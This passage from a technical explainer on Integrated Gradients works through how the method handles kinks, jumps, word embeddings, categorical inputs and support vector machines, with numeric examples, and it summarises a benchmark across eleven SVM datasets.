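The two scores add up to 2, and the output rises from 0 to 2.

Sotoudeh and Thakur turn this calculation into an algorithm for whole networks. It follows the line through the layers and splits it wherever a ReLU switches on or off or a different entry becomes the largest in a pooling window. The gradient is constant within each piece, so computing it once per piece gives an exact result. In theory the number of pieces can grow quickly with depth, but the algorithm often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

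They used the exact scores to check the usual approximation on three classifiers of small colour photographs. With enough left endpoints for the scores to add up to about the right total, individual scores were still off by 25 to 45 per cent on average. The trapezoid rule was much more accurate, even with fewer samples. Kinks therefore do not invalidate the exact scores, but they can make them harder to approximate.

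Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove a stronger result about kinks. They replace every ReLU in a network with softplus, a smooth function

s(z) = ln(1 + exp(αz)) / α

that approaches ReLU as α grows. (This α sets the sharpness of the bend and has nothing to do with the position on the path.) The Integrated Gradients scores of the smooth networks then approach those of the ReLU network, provided that almost all of the path lies where the ReLU network is locally smooth and the softplus gradients converge. For example, we can write min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). From (0, 0) to (1, 3), the scores are:

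| Version | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, α = 1 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Softplus, α = 10 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Softplus, α = 100 | 0.997 | 0.010 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |

A user uneasy about kinks can therefore treat the ReLU scores as those of a very slightly rounded network. Rounding also makes the integral easier to compute. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) proves that, for a one-layer softplus network, a gentler bend reduces the number of steps needed for a given accuracy.

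### Running along a kink

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an exception, which Lerma and Lucas had also noted. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink along the line x₁ = x₂. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on that line, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the path and Integrated Gradients is undefined.

Software returns scores anyway. At a point without a gradient, PyTorch follows a list of rules, and for a function that curves upwards it picks the smallest of the possible slopes. For a tie between two numbers that is (½, ½), and PyTorch's *torch.amax* page confirms the even split. But the choice depends on how the programmer computed the maximum. In *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1*, a discussion on PyTorch's forum, a user ran two versions on a pair of equal numbers and got two different gradients. A third comes from writing the maximum with a ReLU,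 whose slope PyTorch sets to 0 at the kink:

| Code for the maximum | Gradient at a tie | Scores from (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's max over the whole list | (½, ½) | ½, ½ |
| Python's built-in max | (1, 0) | 1, 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ | (0, 1) | 0, 1 |

All three pairs add up to the correct total, 1. This follows from a result by Bolte and Pauwels, who studied what automatic differentiation returns at kinks to justify its use in training. They show that for a broad class of functions, including ordinary ReLU networks, integrating the returned gradients along any absolutely continuous path gives the correct change in output, even if the path runs along a kink. In *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, Traoré (2026) proves a similar result for every continuous function made of finitely many smooth pieces, and notes that the gradient at a kink generally depends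 on how one writes the function.

The completeness check therefore cannot detect this problem, and the individual scores can be badly wrong. Let u = x₁ − x₂ and consider a program that computes

f = 10u − 9 · [ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u)]

The bracket always equals u, so f is x₁ − x₂ and has no kink. Its scores from (0, 0) to (1, 1) should be 1 and −1. But u is 0 along the whole path, and PyTorch sets both ReLU slopes to 0 there, so the software returns 10 and −10. These scores still add up to the correct total of 0.

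Replacing the ReLUs with softplus does not always give a unique answer either, because the result can depend on how the function is written. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the softplus version gives ½ for x₁ and ½ for x₂ at every value of α. Applying the ReLU twice, as in ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂, leaves the function unchanged, but the softplus version then gives ⅓ and ⅔, again at every α.

A path rarely stays on a kink by chance when the inputs are continuous measurements, but ties are more likely in images. If a patch has a uniform colour and the baseline is black, all the values in a max-pooling window can stay equal along the whole path. A user in *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*, another PyTorch discussion, observed that max pooling then sends the entire gradient to a single element. The attribution therefore goes to the chosen pixels and not to their identical neighbours.

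Gradient SHAP can avoid such ties if its baselines vary. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), with (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) as equally likely baselines, neither path runs along the kink, and each feature gets a score of 0.495.

When a path runs close to a kink, the scores are well defined but can be unstable. For max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0), the input (1, 1.01) gives scores of 0 and 1.01, while (1.01, 1) gives 1.01 and 0. Changing each feature by 0.01 moves all the credit from the second feature to the first. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the gradient is Lipschitz. For a feature with range R, slope at most M and a gradient that changes at a rate of at most L, moving the input by a small distance changes the feature's score by at most (M + R·L/2) times that distance.

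### Jumps

A jump is worse than a kink because the integral of the gradient leaves out the change in output at the jump. For example, let F(x₁, x₂) be 1 if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output jumps from 0 to 1 halfway along the path, but F is flat on both sides of the jump, so both slopes are 0 there and both methods return scores of (0, 0).

Taking more samples does not help, because the gradient is zero at each one. Gradient SHAP also returns (0, 0), however many baselines it draws. F is differentiable almost everywhere, so requiring only that would not exclude it. The methods fail on F because it is not continuous.

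If the output is smooth apart from a few jumps along the path, the scores add up to

f(x) − f(x′) − (the sum of the jumps)

For x₁ + F(x₁, x₂), for example, the output rises by 2 but the scores are 1 and 0, and the missing 1 is the height of the jump. Adding steps reduces a completeness gap caused by numerical error but not one caused by jumps, so a gap that settles at a nonzero value is a good sign that the model has jumps.

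The completeness check does not reveal jumps that cancel. Suppose the output goes up by 1 when x₁ passes 0.5 and down by 1 when x₂ passes 0.7. The output is the same at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so scores of 0 for both features pass the check, although reasonable scores would be 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

Estimating slopes numerically gives a different result from automatic differentiation. Suppose we draw a random point on the path, raise x₁ by 0.01 and divide the change in F by 0.01. On average, the increase crosses the threshold in 1 draw out of 200, and the estimated slope is then 100. In all other draws, the estimated slope is 0. The average is therefore ½, a sensible score for x₁, but the estimate is extremely noisy. With 200 draws, there is a 37 per cent chance that none crosses the threshold, and the typical error is about 0.5, as large as the score.

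### Smoothing a jump

We can recover usable gradients by replacing the jump with a steep sigmoid, F(x₁, x₂) ≈ σ(k(x₁ + x₂ − 1)), where k sets the steepness. The features have symmetric roles, so each one gets half of the change in output. As k grows, the scores approach (½, ½), but the slope concentrates in an ever narrower stretch around the middle of the path. The score of either feature is then:

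| Steepness k | Exact | 50 midpoints | 50 right endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

At k = 1,000, all the midpoints miss the steep part, but one right endpoint lands exactly on it, so the right-endpoint sum applies the slope there to a whole step. A steeper sigmoid is closer to the original function but needs proportionally more steps.

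The sigmoid divides the credit in proportion to how much each input contributes to the change in the sum as the path crosses the threshold. If the condition were 2x₁ + x₂ > 1, the scores would approach ⅔ and ⅓, because x₁ contributes twice as much as x₂. This rule is reasonable, but it comes from the smoothing, since the gradient of the original function doesn't determine how to divide the jump.

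The smoothed function is also a different model. With k = 10, it outputs 0.52 for an input with x₁ + x₂ = 1.01, where the original outputs 1. For programs with several comparisons, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) distinguishes between smoothing each comparison separately and smoothing the program as a whole. For a function that is 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere, using sigmoids with k = 1, smoothing each comparison gives 0.53 at the centre, while smoothing the whole program gives 0.46.

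*SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) presents libraries with smooth replacements for many such operations, including rounding, comparison and sorting. The libraries also support straight-through estimation, which uses the original hard function to compute the output and the smooth one to compute the gradient. This preserves the model's predictions, but the attributions still come from the smooth function. If two functions that each use this technique are multiplied, a hard value of 0 in one can cancel the smooth gradient of the other, so Paulus and colleagues recommend applying the technique to the product instead.

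### Three different failures

People often say that a model "has no gradient" when they mean one of three different problems:

| Problem | Example | What the user sees | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient does not exist along the path | max(x₁, x₂) along x₁ = x₂ | Scores with the right total but an arbitrary split | Varied baselines |
| The gradient exists but is zero | A threshold | Zeros and a lasting completeness gap | Explain the score behind the threshold, or smooth it |
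| The software cannot supply the gradient | A model available only through a web service | An error message | Rewrite the model, or estimate slopes numerically |

Merrill and colleagues write that Integrated Gradients cannot be applied to a model built from decision trees because the model's output is piecewise constant "and therefore not differentiable". But the gradient exists everywhere except at the thresholds, and it is zero wherever it exists, so the formula gives zero. Assigning credit for the changes in output at the thresholds requires other rules.

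Hard labels also have a zero gradient, but in practice the user may see an error first. A function that returns the position of the highest score returns an integer, and PyTorch does not compute gradients for integers. Explaining the score that determines the label avoids both problems. For a support vector machine, that score is the decision function.

Binning, which sorts a measurement into ranges before the model uses it, usually affects only that feature's attribution. Suppose a risk score is 0.1 times the number of full decades in a person's age plus 0.02 times their income in thousands of dollars. The score rises by 0.6 between a 25-year-old earning $30,000 and a 47-year-old earning $50,000. Integrated Gradients gives income the correct 0.4 and age 0, so the attributions add up to 0.2 less than the rise. If we treat the number of decades as the feature, it gets the missing 0.2.

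A similar step can come after the model, when its output is converted to a rank. Merrill and colleagues study loan decisions, where lenders often care about an applicant's rank among all applicants. Because rank rises in steps, Merrill and colleagues replace the steps with connected straight lines, which have a usable slope. This does not help if the model itself is piecewise constant.

Quantised networks, which store numbers with few digits to save memory, differ in whether they provide usable gradients. Rounding only the weights, for example from 0.73 to 0.75, keeps the gradients usable because the output still changes smoothly with the input, at a slightly different rate. Rounding the values that pass between layers makes the output change in steps, and its true gradient is zero between steps. Fast integer code may also have no routine for computing gradients.

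By the same reasoning, every computer program computes a step function, because it rounds each result to a limited number of digits. Automatic differentiation avoids the problem by applying the known derivative of each operation, such as 2x for x², instead of measuring how the rounded output changes.

Paulus and colleagues also list top-k selection, which picks the k largest values, among the operations with uninformative gradients. Some large language models use it to choose which few of their many subnetworks, called experts, process each word. The gradient is usable while the selection stays the same, but the output can jump when one expert replaces another along the path, and the scores don't include that jump.

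Software may fail to supply a gradient even when the model is differentiable. PyTorch, for example, computes gradients by recording operations as the program runs. Its no-grad mode and inference mode turn this recording off to save time, so a model run in either one returns correct predictions but no gradients. Evaluation mode, despite its name, leaves the recording on.

### Words and categories

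A language model receives each word, or piece of a word, as a number from a vocabulary list, such as 4,211. A slope with respect to this number would be meaningless, because no words lie between entries 4,211 and 4,212, and the two may be unrelated.

The model first replaces each number with an embedding, a list of values learned in training, often hundreds or thousands long. Everything after that step is ordinary arithmetic on the embeddings, so we can take gradients with respect to them. Integrated Gradients moves all the embeddings from baseline to input and scores each value. We then add up the scores of a word's values to get the word's score. Completeness still holds because adding the scores in groups does not change their total.

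The scores of an embedding's separate values mean little, because they depend on the choice of axes. Suppose a word has the embedding (3, 4), the baseline is (0, 0) and the output is 2e₁ − e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the two values. The values score 6 and −4, so the word scores 2. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the embedding, and adjust the model to match, the predictions stay the same. The values now score 2 and 0, and the word still scores 2. Some displays add up the absolute values of the scores instead, which would give 10 before the rotation and 2 after it.

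Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. This baseline usually matches no word in the vocabulary, and the path from it passes through scaled-down versions of each embedding, which no text produces. A baseline made of real words, or of the special symbol that some models use for a hidden word, is at least an input the model can receive. Achara and colleagues, for example, started from real prompts. But the points between two prompts are blends of their embeddings, which generally match no text either, however many points the integral uses.

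The points between texts matter because a model can behave there in ways that no text reveals. Suppose a text has two positions, and each is either empty, with embedding 0, or contains the word "good", with embedding 1. Consider two models:

A = p₁ + p₂  and  B = p₁ + p₂ + 6 · p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂

The extra term in B is zero whenever p₁ is 0 or 1, so the two models agree on every possible text. For the text "good good" with an empty baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the words scores of 1 and 1 in model A, but 0 and 2 in model B. Both sets of scores are correct for their functions and pass the completeness check. They differ only because the models differ on inputs that can never occur. Shapley values with the same baseline use only real texts here, so they are 1 and 1 for both models.

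Categories such as colours raise the same problem. Programs usually represent them with one column per category, for example (1, 0, 0) for red and (0, 0, 1) for blue. The path from red to blue passes through (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is half red and half blue. Adding up the columns' scores gives one score for colour, but that score still depends on the model's slopes at such blends.

Discretized Integrated Gradients, which Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren proposed in 2021, is meant to keep the path closer to real words. It moves from a word towards the baseline through the embeddings of neighbouring words, and adjusts each point so that every coordinate of the embedding changes in only one direction along the path. The adjusted points are therefore near real words but may not coincide with them, and a sentence made of such points may still be nonsense.

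Sequential Integrated Gradients, from Joseph Enguehard in 2023, instead changes one word at a time from a mask symbol to the actual word, so the rest of the sentence stays intact as real context. By completeness, a word's scores before any rescaling add up to the change in output when the word replaces the mask, a total we could also get by running the model twice without gradients. The method also brings back the problem that two words both score zero when either is enough for the prediction.

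## Support vector machines: where the gradient exists and where it does not

A support vector machine (SVM) computes a score for an input by comparing it with stored training examples, and takes the label from that score. The score is usually smooth, so Integrated Gradients works on it, though not always as well as methods designed for SVMs. Some papers state that Integrated Gradients cannot explain an SVM because an SVM is not differentiable. The label is not differentiable, because it changes only in jumps, but the score usually is.

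### How an SVM computes its score

In its simplest form, an SVM separates two classes, −1 and +1, with a flat boundary. Training picks the boundary with the widest margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. A constant C sets the penalty for examples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. These examples and the ones on the edge of the margin are called support vectors. They alone determine the boundary, so the finished model doesn't need the other examples.

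A flat boundary is often not enough, so most SVMs use a kernel, a function K(u, x) that measures how similar two inputs are. The score of an input x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the support vectors:

f(x) = Σₛ cₛ K(uₛ, x) + b

Here uₛ is a support vector and b is a constant. The weight cₛ is positive for support vectors of class +1 and negative for those of class −1, and its absolute value is at most C. The function f is the decision function, and its sign is the predicted label.

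### The gradient for three kernels

The gradient of f is the sum of the gradients of the kernel terms, with the same weights as in f. The constant b drops out. In the table, u·x is the sum of the products uᵢxᵢ, and the user chooses r, d and γ before training.

| Kernel | K(u, x) | Slope of K with respect to xᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | u·x | uᵢ |
| Polynomial | (u·x + r)ᵈ | d(u·x + r)ᵈ⁻¹uᵢ |
| Gaussian | exp(−γ‖x − u‖²) | 2γ(uᵢ − xᵢ) exp(−γ‖x − u‖²) |

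With a linear kernel, the SVM is a linear model. Its slopes are the same everywhere, so the score of feature i is (Σₛ cₛuₛᵢ)(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

For a polynomial kernel, Integrated Gradients divides the change in each kernel term among the features in proportion to uᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). For example, if K = (u·x + 1)² with u = (1, 2), the kernel rises from 1 at the baseline (0, 0) to 36 at the input (3, 1). The products are 3 and 2, so the features score 21 and 14 of the 35-point increase.

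With a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, the gradient points towards support vectors of class +1 and away from those of class −1. Each support vector's effect on the gradient is zero at the vector itself, strongest at a distance of 1/√(2γ), and close to zero far away.

### An example with two support vectors

Consider an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, γ = 0.2, and the score

f(x) = exp(−0.2‖x − (1, 2)‖²) − exp(−0.2‖x‖²)

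It has a support vector of class +1 at (1, 2) and one of class −1 at (0, 0). Training an SVM on just these two points with C = 1 produces exactly these weights. We explain the input (1, 2) with (0, 0) as the baseline, so the points on the line are (α, 2α) and the slopes are

∂f/∂x₁ = 0.4 · [(1 − α) exp(−(1 − α)²) + α exp(−α²)]  and  ∂f/∂x₂ = 2 · ∂f/∂x₁

| α | Score | Slopes of the score | Label | Slopes of the label |
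|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.632 | 0.147, 0.294 | −1 | 0, 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.370 | 0.265, 0.530 | −1 | 0, 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.370 | 0.265, 0.530 | +1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.147, 0.294 | +1 | 0, 0 |

The average of the bracket from α = 0 to 1 is 0.632, so the average slopes are 0.253 and 0.506. Multiplying them by the changes in the features, 1 and 2, gives scores of 0.253 and 1.011. These add up to 1.264, which is the rise in f. The score for x₂ is four times the score for x₁ because x₂ has twice the average slope and changes by twice as much. The function is so smooth that ten integration steps are enough to get within 0.4 per cent of the exact scores. Shapley values with the same baseline are similar, at 0.263 and 1.001.

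The label jumps from −1 to +1 at α = 0.5, and Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0) for it, as it does for a neural network's label.

### The claim in print

SHAP's documentation describes Integrated Gradients as a method "designed for differentiable models". Whether an SVM is differentiable depends on which of its outputs we mean.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) write in *Concept Activation Regions* that support vector classifiers are "non-differentiable functions of the input" and therefore incompatible with methods such as Integrated Gradients. They use SVMs to test whether a layer of a neural network encodes a concept such as stripes, given example images with and without stripes. Their statement is correct for the SVM as they define it, a function that returns 0 or 1. It doesn't apply to the score that the SVM thresholds to get that output, which is smooth for the Gaussian kernel they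 mostly use.

Instead of that score, they apply Integrated Gradients to a "concept density", the average kernel similarity to the examples with the concept minus the average similarity to those without it. Like an SVM's score, this is a weighted sum of kernels, but every example counts equally, whereas an SVM uses only its support vectors and gives them different weights.

Crabbé and van der Schaar first tried a density that used only the support vectors, but the feature scores often came out close to zero. They suggest that the Gaussian kernel decays so quickly that an input far from every support vector has almost no gradient. The gradient still exists there, but its small size is a problem for gradient methods. Using all the examples reduced the problem but took more computation, so they used at most 250 examples with each concept and 250 without it.

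Grad-CAM uses gradients to highlight the important regions of an image. In *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, Omae and Takahashi (2025) note that the method cannot be applied directly to image networks that end in an SVM. They solve the problem by separating the SVM's score from its sign and deriving exact gradients of the score for linear and Gaussian kernels. Integrated Gradients could use the same gradients.

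Terminology probably adds to the confusion. *Fast and interpretable Support Vector Classification based on the truncated ANOVA decomposition* (2024) uses "decision function" for the classifier that returns −1 or +1, while Baehrens and colleagues use it for the real-valued score. The claim that the decision function is not differentiable is true of the classifier but usually false of the score.

Standard SVM software trains a model by solving a quadratic optimisation problem rather than by gradient descent, but the model's score still has a gradient with respect to the input. *Advances, opportunities, and challenges in methods for interrogating the structure activity relationships*, a review of work on natural products, says that gradient methods "can only be used on models trained by gradient descent". This is too strict for SVMs, as it is for linear regression.

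### The hinge loss

SVM training does involve a function with a kink, the hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − y · f(x))

where y is the correct class, −1 or +1. The loss is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, and it grows steadily as the example moves inside the margin and across the boundary. The kink is where y · f(x) = 1. *Machine Learning Mutation-Acyclicity of Quivers* (2024), which uses SVMs to classify a kind of mathematical diagram, describes training as a search for the parameters that minimise this loss.

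The kink in the hinge loss affects training, but the trained SVM's score f(x) doesn't contain that loss. Suppose a linear SVM has the score f(x) = 2x, and take an example with x = 2 and y = +1. The score is 4 and its slope is 2, while the hinge loss and its slope with respect to x are both 0. Differentiating the loss by mistake would give a gradient of all zeros for every example that the SVM classifies correctly and outside the margin.

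### Kernels on discrete data

Some kernels have kinks. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ Σᵢ|xᵢ − uᵢ|), has one wherever a feature equals its value in a support vector. Integrated Gradients can still work when its path crosses such kinks. Kernels that compare discrete objects, such as words or molecules, are a more serious obstacle.

Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a list of zeros and ones that records which substructures it contains. The Tanimoto kernel divides the number of substructures that two molecules share by the number that at least one of them contains. As with words and categories, the path between two fingerprints passes through values such as 0.4, which no fingerprint contains, and this definition doesn't determine the kernel's value at those points.

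We can extend the kernel to such values, but in more than one way. Two possible formulas are

(u·x) / (u·u + x·x − u·x)  and  (u·x) / (Σuᵢ + Σxᵢ − u·x)

They agree on every real fingerprint because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Now suppose a support vector contains substructures 1 and 2, and the molecule we want to explain contains 1 and 3. They share one substructure out of three, so their similarity is ⅓. With an empty fingerprint as the baseline, the scores are:

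| Method | Substructure 1 | Substructure 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, formula with x·x | 0.451 | −0.118 |
| Integrated Gradients, formula with Σxᵢ | 0.405 | −0.072 |
| Shapley values | 0.417 | −0.083 |

Both rows for Integrated Gradients pass the completeness check, and we have no chemical reason to prefer either one. Shapley values use only actual fingerprints, so they don't depend on how we extend the kernel.

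### Exact Shapley values for SVMs

Shapley values usually take too long to compute exactly, but a symmetry in the Tanimoto kernel reduces the work. For each support vector, the substructures fall into a few groups, such as those found in both the molecule and the support vector and those found in only one of them. The kernel's value depends only on how many substructures from each group are included, not on which ones. With 10 substructures in one group and 20 in another, there are more than a billion possible sets but only 11 × 21 = 231 combinations of counts. Shapley values are linear, so we can compute them separately for each support vector and add them up with the weights cₛ.

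*Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models* used exact Shapley values to compare models on 21 pairs of compound classes. At the time, the calculation worked only with the Tanimoto kernel. Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023) extended it to the Gaussian kernel in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*. Their algorithm requires features that are either 0 or 1, so it does not cover measurements such as blood pressure.

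Both papers report that approximate SHAP values correlated poorly with exact Shapley values for Tanimoto SVMs, which is a reason for chemists to be cautious about relying on SHAP for these models. Both cite the same earlier study, however, so their reports count as one piece of evidence. Part of the disagreement between the approximate and exact values may come from how each method treats absent features. If so, drawing more samples would not remove that part.

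### Getting gradients out of SVM software

The usual obstacle in practice is software. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns an SVM's labels and scores but not its gradients, so users tend to choose methods that need only predictions, such as Kernel SHAP. A tutorial for Alibi, a library of explanation methods, uses Kernel SHAP to explain a Gaussian SVM trained on 142 wines with scikit-learn.

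Applying Integrated Gradients takes a little more work but no retraining:

1. Read the support vectors, their weights, b and γ from the trained model.
2. Write f(x) in a framework that computes gradients, such as PyTorch, including any rescaling of the inputs.
3. Check on a sample of inputs that the new function returns the same scores as the original.
4. Run Integrated Gradients on the new function.

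With three or more classes, scikit-learn trains one SVM for each pair of classes. By default, the score it returns for each class is the number of pairwise decisions in favor of that class, plus a term between −⅓ and ⅓ that reflects the underlying pairwise scores. The number of decisions changes in jumps, so the returned scores are a poor target for Integrated Gradients, even though every pairwise score is smooth. It is better to explain the pairwise scores, for example the one between the predicted class and the second-ranked class.

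Many packages can also convert the score of a two-class SVM into a probability by fitting a sigmoid to it. The probability is smooth too, so gradients can explain either the score or the probability. *Machine learning model with post-hoc SHAP interpretation*, which predicts whether a foot deformity will return after surgery, acknowledges that its records do not show whether its SHAP values explain the SVM's probability or its decision-function score, so the units of those values are unknown.

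An SVM that uses these kernels can also be explained without gradients. *Explaining Support Vector Machines* (Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues, 2016) uses colour-coded charts to explain SVMs with linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels.

### Gaussian processes

The closest precedent for Integrated Gradients on SVMs comes from Gaussian processes. Like SVMs, these models predict with a weighted sum of kernels, but they also estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Baehrens and colleagues derived the gradient of a Gaussian process classifier's probability, which depends on both the score and its variance. A score of 1 gives a probability of 0.84 when the variance is 0 but only 0.69 when it is 3. Changing a feature can therefore change the probability without changing the score, if it moves the input to a region where the model is less certain.

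*Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models* (Seitz, 2022) applies Integrated Gradients to these models. The method requires a differentiable kernel, and Seitz notes that most popular kernels are differentiable. On Boston housing data, the average number of rooms raised the predicted house value most, and the share of lower-status residents lowered it most.

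Seitz approximated the integral with a sum, expecting an exact solution to be "tedious at best and impossible at worst". Butler, Feng and Djurić later derived an exact solution for the Gaussian kernel in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024). For each training example, they express the integral of the kernel's slope in terms of the error function, which most mathematical software provides. A feature's score is the weighted sum of these integrals. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel has the same form as their Gaussian process model, so inserting the SVM's support vectors and weights into the formula gives its exact Integrated Gradients scores.

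Butler and colleagues also derive a variance for each feature's score, which shows how much the model's uncertainty affects the explanation. The variance is zero for a feature at its baseline value and generally grows as the feature moves away from it. An ordinary SVM has no estimate of its own uncertainty, so this variance does not apply to it. For classification, the sigmoid rules out an exact formula, so Seitz approximates the average score.

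### Bumps around the support vectors

A Gaussian kernel is highest at its support vector and falls off in every direction. The score therefore has bumps around the support vectors of class +1 and dips around those of class −1, and its slope can be misleading.

In the two-support-vector example, the label is +1 for every input closer to (1, 2) than to (0, 0), that is, where 2x₁ + 4x₂ > 5. Raising x₁ always moves an input further towards the +1 side. But raising x₁ from 1 to 3 with x₂ fixed at 2 lowers the score from 0.632 to 0.375, because the input moves away from the support vector at (1, 2). At (3, 2) the slope for x₁ is −0.27, so gradient times input gives x₁ a score of −0.81, as if its high value were evidence for class −1.

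Baehrens and colleagues had already described this problem for SVMs. Far from all the training data, the score returns to a constant, and as it approaches that constant, its gradient points in the wrong direction. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the bumps and dips near the training examples.

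The size of γ determines how narrow the bumps are. Suppose an input is at distance 1 from a support vector:

| γ | Similarity at distance 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

With γ = 0.01, the score is nearly linear over this distance and the bumps cause no trouble. With γ = 10, the support vector contributes almost nothing to the gradient at an input this far away.

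Integrated Gradients is less exposed to the problem because it also uses slopes from other parts of the line. For the input (3, 2), with (0, 0) as the baseline, it gives x₁ a score of 0.23 and x₂ a score of 0.78. A third of the way along the line, x₁ passes the peak at x₁ = 1, and after that the support vector at (1, 2) lowers x₁'s score.

### Rewriting the SVM as a network

Bley and colleagues remove the bumps by replacing the score with another function that gives the same labels. Let P be the input's total weighted similarity to the support vectors of class +1, and N its total weighted similarity to those of class −1, with the weights taken as positive in both. If b is positive we add it to P, and if it is negative we add its size to N. The SVM's score is then f = P − N. The replacement is

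g(x) = (1/γ) · ln(P/N)

Both functions are positive when P is larger than N and negative when it is smaller, so the labels agree for every input.

When b is zero, g is equivalent to a network with three layers. Its first layer has one unit for each pair of support vectors from opposite classes, u₊ and u₋, with weights c₊ and c₋:

z = 2(u₊ − u₋)·(x − m) + (1/γ) · ln(c₊/|c₋|)

where m is the midpoint between the two. This is a linear function that increases from u₋ towards u₊ and keeps increasing beyond it. The next layer takes a smooth version of the maximum over the support vectors of class +1, and the last takes a smooth version of the minimum over those of class −1. A nonzero b requires one additional unit.

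The example has only one pair of support vectors, so the network reduces to g = 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, a straight line with no bumps. For the input (3, 2) and the baseline (0, 0), the scores are:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input on f | −0.81 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients on f | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients on g | 6 | 8 |

Although f and g have different units, we can compare x₁'s share of the total, which is 22 per cent on f and 43 per cent on g.

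Neither share is wrong, because f and g are different functions. The score f decreases far from the training data, while g continues to rise. It makes sense to explain g to find out why an input is on one side of the boundary, but we need to explain f to find out why its score was 0.375 and not 0.632.

Baehrens and colleagues proposed a closely related solution in 2009. They replaced the SVM with a simpler classifier that computes the probability of class +1 as P/(P + N), where P and N are totals over all the training examples, weighted equally. For the same totals, this probability is a sigmoid of γ · g, so it also compares the two classes by ratio rather than difference. Unlike g, which reproduces the SVM's labels exactly, the simpler classifier only approximates them.

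Bley and colleagues explain g with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network by fixed rules. Feature i gets

Σ p₊p₋ · wᵢ(xᵢ − ηmᵢ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of support vectors, w = 2(u₊ − u₋), and the factors p₊ and p₋ give most of the weight to the support vectors nearest the input. The setting η acts as a choice of baseline. At η = 0 the comparison is with the origin, and at η = 1 it is with the midpoint between the two classes. For the input (3, 2), this gives scores of 6 and 8 at η = 0, but 5 and 4 at η = 1. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the SVM twice.

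### A test on eleven datasets

Bley and colleagues compared their method with Integrated Gradients and other methods on Gaussian SVMs trained on eleven datasets. Nine are tabular, on subjects from wine and concrete to diabetes risk, and two contain medical images. For each dataset, they chose γ and C by cross-validation and set aside 300 examples for testing the explanations.

They ran Integrated Gradients with 10 steps and used the origin as the baseline. The origin is the average input because they had centred the data. For SHAP, they estimated Shapley values by removing features in 10 random orders. For occlusion, they set features to their averages and recorded the change in the score.

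The test removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and fills each gap with values that fit the remaining features. After each removal it records +1 if the label is unchanged and −1 if it has flipped. The result is the average over all removals and examples, so it lies between −1 and 1. A lower value is better because it means the label flipped early.

| Dataset | γ | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Occlusion | LRP |
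|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST (images) | 3 | 0.338 | 0.345 | 0.185 | 0.040 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (images) | 3 | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.494 | 0.354 |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| Car evaluation | 3 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| Catalyst | 3 | −0.047 | −0.040 | −0.186 | −0.116 |
| Concrete | 3 | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.691 | 0.655 |
| Diabetes risk | 3 | 0.352 | 0.336 | 0.318 | 0.234 |
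| Raisins | 0.3 | 0.606 | 0.601 | 0.617 | 0.611 |
| Real estate | 10 | 0.428 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.385 |
| Rice | 1 | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.686 | 0.696 |
| Wine quality | 10 | 0.355 | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.277 |

Integrated Gradients produced usable scores for all eleven SVMs. It did about as well as SHAP, with an average of 0.41 against 0.40. The difference between the two was larger than the dataset's largest reported standard deviation only for real estate and wine, where SHAP did better. Integrated Gradients did better than gradient times input on seven datasets, equally well on one and worse on three.

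LRP did better than Integrated Gradients on nine of the eleven datasets, with an average of 0.34. For breast cancer, where γ is 0.01 and the SVM is almost linear, the four methods in the table are nearly tied, as expected. Bley and colleagues link LRP's advantage elsewhere to high γ. But γ cannot be the only factor, because LRP's lead over Integrated Gradients is largest on the two image datasets, with γ = 3, and much smaller on the two with γ = 10. The number of features probably matters too.

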